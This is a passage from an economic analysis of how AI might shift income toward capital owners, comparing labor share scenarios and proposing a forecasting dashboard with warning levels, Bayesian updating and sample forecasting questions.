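| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share, start of 2027 | 59.8% | 59.3% | 58.6% |
| Labor share, start of 2028 | 59.7% | 58.7% | 56.2% |
| Labor share, start of 2029 | 59.6% | 57.7% | 51.5% |
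| Labor share, start of 2030 | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

(The 2030 figures are the published ones. The earlier labor shares are approximations from the paper's equations.)

The projected labor share depends heavily on how fast companies can add capital. In the extreme scenario, it would be 41.2% in 2030 if capital responded much less to higher returns, and 49.1% if investors supplied any amount at the usual return.

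In the extreme scenario, total labor income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while capital income is 81% higher. Nearly all of the growth that AI adds therefore goes to owners of capital, but the model does not include data on who they are. Under Milanovic's formula, a 14.8-point rise in the capital share would raise the US Gini by up to 0.06 if ownership stayed as it is. Wage changes could offset part of this increase. Pay is 11.5% lower than without AI in office and professional jobs and 33.6% higher in other jobs. Since office and professional workers earn more on average today, the pay gap between the groups would narrow.

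### Which scenarios would diverge first?

The two sets of forecasts start from different labor shares. Karger and colleagues use the BLS measure, which was 55.5% in early 2025, while Korinek and colleagues use a conventional 60%. Yearly changes in the forecasts are therefore easier to compare than levels.

| Scenario | Labor share, points a year to 2030 | Top 10% wealth share, points a year to 2030 |
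|---|---|---|
| Economists, slow | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Economists, overall | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Economists, moderate | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Economists, rapid | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Institute, modest | −0.1 | No forecast |
| Institute, substantial | −1.1 | No forecast |
| Institute, extreme | −4.5 | No forecast |

The extreme scenario would be the first to stand out from the others. Its labor share falls by about 2.4 points during 2027, six times the size of the June 2026 revision, so the difference should be clear in data published by early 2028. Korinek and colleagues say their scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, but in their own equations about a quarter of the labor share's divergence comes earlier. In the substantial scenario, the labor share falls by only about 0.6 points in 2027, which a revision could hide, so distinguishing it from the modest scenario would take another year of data.

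The economists' scenarios diverge more slowly. In the rapid-progress scenario, the labor share takes a little over two years to fall one percentage point below its overall forecast. The top 10%'s wealth share takes about four years to rise one point above its overall forecast, and the wealth data are published late.

The labor share falls by 3.5 points in the economists' rapid scenario and by 14.8 in the institute's extreme scenario, although both assume very capable AI. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumptions about adoption. The extreme scenario assumes that by 2030 AI handles 60% of the work it can affect, while many of the economists expected adoption to be slow, as it was with electricity and personal computers. Karger and colleagues likewise found that economists disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

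The labor share has fallen faster than most of these economists expected. It was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, below their moderate forecast for 2030 (54.0%) and about four-fifths of the way to their rapid one (52.0%). But based on the institute's model, AI seems to have caused only a small part of the fall. The model's inputs for mid-2026 have AI involved in 1.4% of all work, which by the formula above would have lowered the labor share by 0.2 to 0.8 points since 2024. The BLS share fell 2.5 points between early 2025 and mid-2026. The researchers call their estimate of AI's reach conservative, and it uses data from late 2025, so the true effect could be larger. Even so, the labor share could reach the rapid scenario's level years early without AI being the main cause.

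## What should a forecasting dashboard track?

A good dashboard would track about a dozen existing series, save every figure as first published, and raise an alarm only when series built from different data agree. Share prices and tax receipts can trigger an alarm within days. Quarterly national statistics can then strengthen or weaken it, and surveys and tax returns can check it years later. None of these series measures everything that AI companies' owners gain, so an alarm can only change the estimated probability that AI is concentrating returns.

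### Twelve series in three groups

| Series | Publisher | Frequency | Publication lag | Typical revision | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST SIGNALS | | | | | | |
| AI companies' share prices | Stock exchanges | Continuous | None | None | Gains that investors expect owners to make | Private companies; who owns the shares |
| Real-time billionaire list | Forbes | Daily | None | Irregular, as filings appear | Founders' gains, company by company | Most staff; many debts |
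| California income tax withholding | State agencies | Daily to monthly | Days to weeks | Minimal | Taxable stock pay | Shares that staff keep; other states |
| Private funding rounds | Companies, news outlets | Irregular | Days | None, but prices go out of date | Gains before a listing | Lower value of ordinary shares |
| QUARTERLY CONFIRMATION | | | | | | |
| AI companies' accounts | Listed companies | Quarterly | Weeks | Rare | Revenue, profit, share awards | Most individual owners |
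| Labor share | BLS | Quarterly | 5 weeks | Up to 0.4 points within a month | Lost wages | Concentration among the highly paid |
| Corporate profits | BEA | Quarterly | 8 weeks | Small in 2026, but can reverse a change | Income moving to companies | Who owns the companies |
| Top 0.1% wealth share | Federal Reserve | Quarterly | 11 weeks | Tenths of a point; more after a new survey | Stock market gains at the top | Which shareholders gained |
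| Top 0.01% income share | Realtime Inequality | Quarterly | 2 to 3 months | Irregular, as tax data arrive | Rising profits and top pay | Changes in ownership |
| YEARLY OR LATER VERIFICATION | | | | | | |
| Household income Gini | Census Bureau | Yearly | 8½ months | Rare, apart from new methods | Broad losses of pay | Capital gains; the very top |
| Top income shares from tax returns | Piketty and Saez | Yearly | Over 2 years | Minor, apart from new methods | Realized gains at the very top | Unrealized gains |
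| Survey of Consumer Finances | Federal Reserve | Every 3 years | About 10 months | Minor | Who owns which assets | The Forbes 400 |

The table leaves out the Palma ratio, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the gap between the return on capital and economic growth. Each can stay level or fall while a small group gains.

A dashboard should track profits alongside the labor share, because owners do not receive all the income that workers lose. In a Tax Foundation breakdown, workers received 50.4 cents of each dollar of US income, and about 17 cents clearly went to capital as after-tax profits, interest and rent. The rest includes depreciation, taxes and the income of the self-employed.

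BEA (2021) judges the reliability of its GDP estimates by how large revisions are and how often they change a figure's direction. Changes of direction matter more for an alarm. CEPR's *Profit Shares and Revised GDP Data* (2019) reports that early data showed a slightly higher US profit share in 2018 than in 2017, but revised data showed a fall of 0.4 points. So the small revision to profits in 2026 is only limited reassurance. BLS found that its estimate of quarterly productivity growth changed sign between the first and third releases in 7 of 79 quarters. Revisions to those data become negligible only after five years, according to Glaser, Meyer and colleagues.

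### How to set a warning level

1. Collect the changes in each series as first published, over as many past quarters as possible. The Philadelphia Fed's *Data Files* contain the first, second and third releases of GDP and many related series.
2. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate. At 10%, the warning level is the change that only one past quarter in ten exceeded.
3. Require agreement between at least two series that use different underlying data.

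A dashboard of twelve series would often raise false alarms if any one series could trigger an alarm by itself. If each had a 10% false-alarm rate and all were independent, at least one would give a false alarm in 72% of quarters (1 − 0.9¹²). Suppose instead that an analyst uses three independent series with the same false-alarm rate, each of which detects 60% of real cases, and requires any two to agree. False alarms would then occur in 2.8% of quarters, and detection would rise slightly, from 60% for a single series to 65%.

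Research on recessions shows that requiring two indicators to agree can also make a warning faster. The Sahm rule signals a US recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises 0.5 percentage points above its low of the previous year. *Has the Recession Started?* (2024) adds a second condition, a similar fall in job vacancies. With both conditions, a lower threshold of 0.3 points would have produced no false alarms between 1960 and 2022.

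An indicator with no false alarms over one period can still fail in another period or country. The Sahm rule had none between 1960 and 2022, but it signaled a recession in August 2024 that never came. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) reports earlier false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959, and finds that the rule works poorly in Japan. Warning levels for AI-driven concentration would probably also need separate calibration in each country.

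Another reason for caution is that many different rules can fit the past. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, combined 4,356 indicators with 2,500 thresholds to make almost 11 million rules. Of these, 137,457 identified all twelve US recessions from 1947 to 2021 without a false alarm. They kept the two that best combined speed with consistent timing, which detected recessions about three months after they began.

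Indicators of AI-driven concentration are harder to calibrate because there is no official list of past episodes. Analysts can use data from before generative AI to estimate how often a series gives false alarms, but they have to assume how often it would detect actual AI-driven concentration.

One rule from Sikand and Zhang's method would work well in this dashboard. After an alarm, their method cannot signal a new recession until the indicator has returned to zero, so a series that fluctuates around its warning level doesn't set off repeated alarms about the same event.

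### A worked example with the labor share

In this example, the dashboard raises an alarm if the labor share falls by more in one quarter than in any quarter of 2024 or 2025. If nothing has changed, the new quarter is as likely as any of those eight to have the largest fall, so the false-alarm rate is one in nine, or about 11%.

FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site, republishes the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) labor share as an index. The index was 95.247 for the last quarter of 2025 in the March 2026 vintage of FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, and the published share was 53.8%, so one index point equals about 0.565 percentage points. The changes below come from this index and from BLS figures for unit labor costs and prices.

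| Change in the labor share, percentage points | March 2026 vintage | November 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| Largest quarterly fall in 2024 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Q1 2025 | +0.53 | +0.29 |
| Q2 2025 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
| Q3 2025 | −0.78 | −0.48 |
| Q4 2025 | −0.05 | +0.22 |
| Warning level | A fall of more than 0.78 | A fall of more than 0.48 |
| Q2 2026 | Not yet published | −0.65 |

The same rule gives a warning level of 0.78 points with the March data and 0.48 points with the November data. The fall of 0.65 points in the second quarter of 2026 exceeds the November level but not the March one, so an analyst who compared the revised change with the old warning level would have missed the warning.

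Comparing first releases only with each other avoids this mismatch. In August, GDN Online reported that the share had fallen 0.8 points, from 53.7% to 52.9%. Because of rounding, 52.9% is too close to the March level to tell which is lower. The March level is also only an approximation, because seven of its eight quarters had already been revised at least once.

Eight quarters are also too few to set a reliable warning level. FRED's older figures include falls of 0.67 and 0.68 points in the second and third quarters of 2019, long before ChatGPT. Adding the four quarters of 2019 and four from 2014 and 2015 raises the November warning level to 0.68 points and lowers the false-alarm rate to one in seventeen (6%). The fall in the second quarter of 2026 is then slightly too small to trigger an alarm.

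Changes over a full year are usually more reliable, but the annual update of the national accounts can alter them too. The labor share fell by 1.8 points over the year to the second quarter in the August 2026 vintage, but by only about 1.0 in the November vintage. Estimates of pay and output had changed repeatedly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put the annualized growth of unit labor costs for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. The estimate was 4.6% in May, according to Sethi, in *Productivity*, and 2.1% in June, according to Quartz (2026). By November it was 4.7%.

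An annual fall of 1.8 points looks much more unusual than a fall of 1.0. A related yearly labor share in FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* fell by at least 1.0 point in three of the thirteen years from 1988 to 2000, but by 1.8 points only once. The August figure of 1.8 would have matched the largest fall of that period, while the November figure of 1.0 was fairly ordinary. A dashboard should therefore mark any labor share alarm as provisional until the next annual update.

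### How much should one signal change the probability?

Suppose a signal appears in 60% of quarters in which AI is concentrating returns and in 10% of quarters in which it is not. An analyst starts with a 20% probability of concentration. Out of 100 quarters, 20 would have concentration and produce 12 signals, and the other 80 would produce 8 false ones. Since 12 of the 20 signals would be correct, seeing one raises the probability from 20% to 60%. If no signal appears, the probability falls to 10%.

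Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (signal rate with concentration / signal rate without it)

The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying them by 60/10 gives new odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the signal appeared in 30% of quarters without concentration instead of 10%, the probability would rise to only 33%.

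If a second signal had the same two rates and was independent of the first, it would raise the odds from 1.5 to 9, a probability of 90%. Independent here means that once we know whether AI is concentrating returns, the first signal doesn't help predict the second.

Signals that depend on the same share prices fail this test. A rise in AI shares increases founders' fortunes on the Forbes list and, later, probably the Federal Reserve's top 0.1% wealth share. Suppose a signal from Forbes has raised the probability of concentration to 60%, and the Federal Reserve series then also signals 90% of the time if there is concentration and 80% of the time if there isn't. The second signal multiplies the odds by only 90/80, from 1.5 to about 1.7, which raises the probability to 63%, not to 90%.

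Other pairs in the dashboard have a similar problem. BLS takes most of its pay and output data from BEA, which also publishes the profit figures, so one error could make the labor share look too low and profits too high. Successive quarters of the same stock market boom are not independent either. The labor share and AI companies' reported revenue make a better pair because they come from different records. Revenue also helps show whether AI is large enough to explain the lost wages.

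### Three sample forecasting questions

A forecasting question has to specify which release of the data will settle it, because revisions can change the answer. The answer to "Did the labor share fall in the last quarter of 2025?" was yes in March 2026 and no in November. The question also needs a rule for missing or delayed releases. BLS never published a preliminary productivity estimate for the last quarter of 2018 because of a government shutdown, and the 2025 shutdown delayed other releases.

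1. *Labor share.* Will the labor share in the US nonfarm business sector be at least 3% lower in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the fourth quarter of 2025? Use series PRS85006173 on FRED and take both values from the preliminary BLS release due on February 4, 2027. Ignore later revisions. If BLS postpones or cancels that release, use the first one that includes the fourth quarter of 2026. Cancel the question if none appears by June 30, 2027.

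2. *Top wealth share.* Will the top 0.1% of US households hold a share of net worth at least 1.0 percentage point higher at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2025? Use series WFRBSTP1300 on FRED and take both values from the first Distributional Financial Accounts release that includes the fourth quarter of 2026, expected in March 2027. Ignore later revisions. Cancel the question if no such release appears by June 30, 2027.

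3. *Share awards.* Will Anthropic report fewer than 1.5 billion employee stock options outstanding on December 31, 2026? Use the company's first annual report on Form 10-K, adjust for any stock split after November 19, 2026, and ignore amended reports. Cancel the question if the company has not filed by June 30, 2027.

The 3% fall in the labor share in the first question is about 1.6 percentage points. In the November vintage of FRED's index, the labor share for the third quarter of 2026 was already 2.0% below its level in the last quarter of 2025. The second question uses a deadline because FRED lists no date for the next update of *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%*, which comes from the same release. Comparing two quarters from one release protects against a false jump if the Federal Reserve adds its 2025 survey between releases.

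Anthropic had about 1.8 billion options outstanding before its listing, so a yes to the third question would suggest that staff were turning paper gains into shares. It would be weaker evidence of taxable pay, because not all options count as wages. The total would also fall if staff left and forfeited their options.

### The data that would help most

*Linked tax and ownership records* would be the most informative addition, because they could show whether the owners of fast-growing AI companies are already rich and whether their share of income is rising. The IRS already holds much of this data, including workers' pay and the profits of pass-through owners. The main gap is that ordinary corporations do not give the IRS a full list of shareholders every year. The Treasury began building a register of people who own or control companies, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the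 United States.

*Company-level share awards* would be the fastest addition. Employers already report income from many stock options under a separate code on workers' annual wage forms, but they combine other share awards with ordinary pay. A separate code for those awards would let the IRS publish totals by industry within months. Tax withholding data could be available even sooner. Employers must deposit payroll tax by the next business day once they accumulate $100,000 of it, so the Treasury, which now publishes only a daily national figure, could also publish weekly totals by industry.

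*Private share registers* list who owns a company before it goes public. Companies, their lawyers and share-management platforms such as Carta hold these records. Combined with share prices from funding rounds, the registers would reveal founders' and employees' gains years before a listing.

Privacy is the strongest objection. A database linking people to their companies and tax returns would attract thieves and could help a government target its opponents. Removing names does not protect people's privacy when a few fortunes make up most of a published total. Suppose one AI founder owns $300 billion, another owns $150 billion, and a statistical agency publishes only the total for all AI founders, $500 billion. The second founder can subtract their own $150 billion and conclude that the first owns at most $350 billion, which is within 17% of the true figure.

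Statistical agencies already have ways to reduce this risk. They can let approved researchers work with linked records on secure computers, refuse to publish totals that one or two people dominate, and combine small industries. Combining industries could mean reporting all software and computing companies together, which would make it harder to attribute concentration to AI. Norway accepts much less privacy and lets anyone request information from its register of company shareholders. The United States could produce useful statistics without going that far.

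The expense of linking ownership records is a serious objection, because the IRS is already short of staff. Private registers are also expensive to standardize, since each company can have several classes of shares, options and convertible notes. Totals for share awards and withholding would cost much less because employers already submit most of the data. These totals are the best place to start, though they would miss founders who keep their shares.

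### Should the dashboard produce a single index?

A single index would be easier to follow than twelve rows and would give forecasters one target instead of several questions about obscure statistics. Averaging independent series would also cancel out some of their errors. Sikand and Zhang do something similar for recessions by converting the signals from their two rules into probabilities and averaging them.

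But an index needs weights, and there are no past episodes of AI-driven concentration from which to estimate them. Equal weights are also a choice. Suppose an index averages five series, three of which rise with share prices. If a stock market boom pushes those three to two standard deviations above normal, the index rises by 1.2 (3 × 2 / 5). If AI instead displaces workers and only the labor share changes by two standard deviations, the index rises by 0.4, a third as much.

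The components of a single index could also cancel each other out. If AI companies' staff exercised many stock options, the labor share and top wealth shares might both rise. An index that treated a higher labor share as a sign of less concentration could then stay flat, even though both increases came from the same small group's gains. The index's past values would also change whenever an agency revised any component.

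The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Transformation Tracker* rates its twelve indicators separately, and a dashboard for concentration should do the same. If it needs a headline number, the best choice is the probability from Bayes' rule, published with the assumed signal rates and a record of which series share data. Readers who think the false-alarm rate is 30% instead of 10% can then recalculate the probability.
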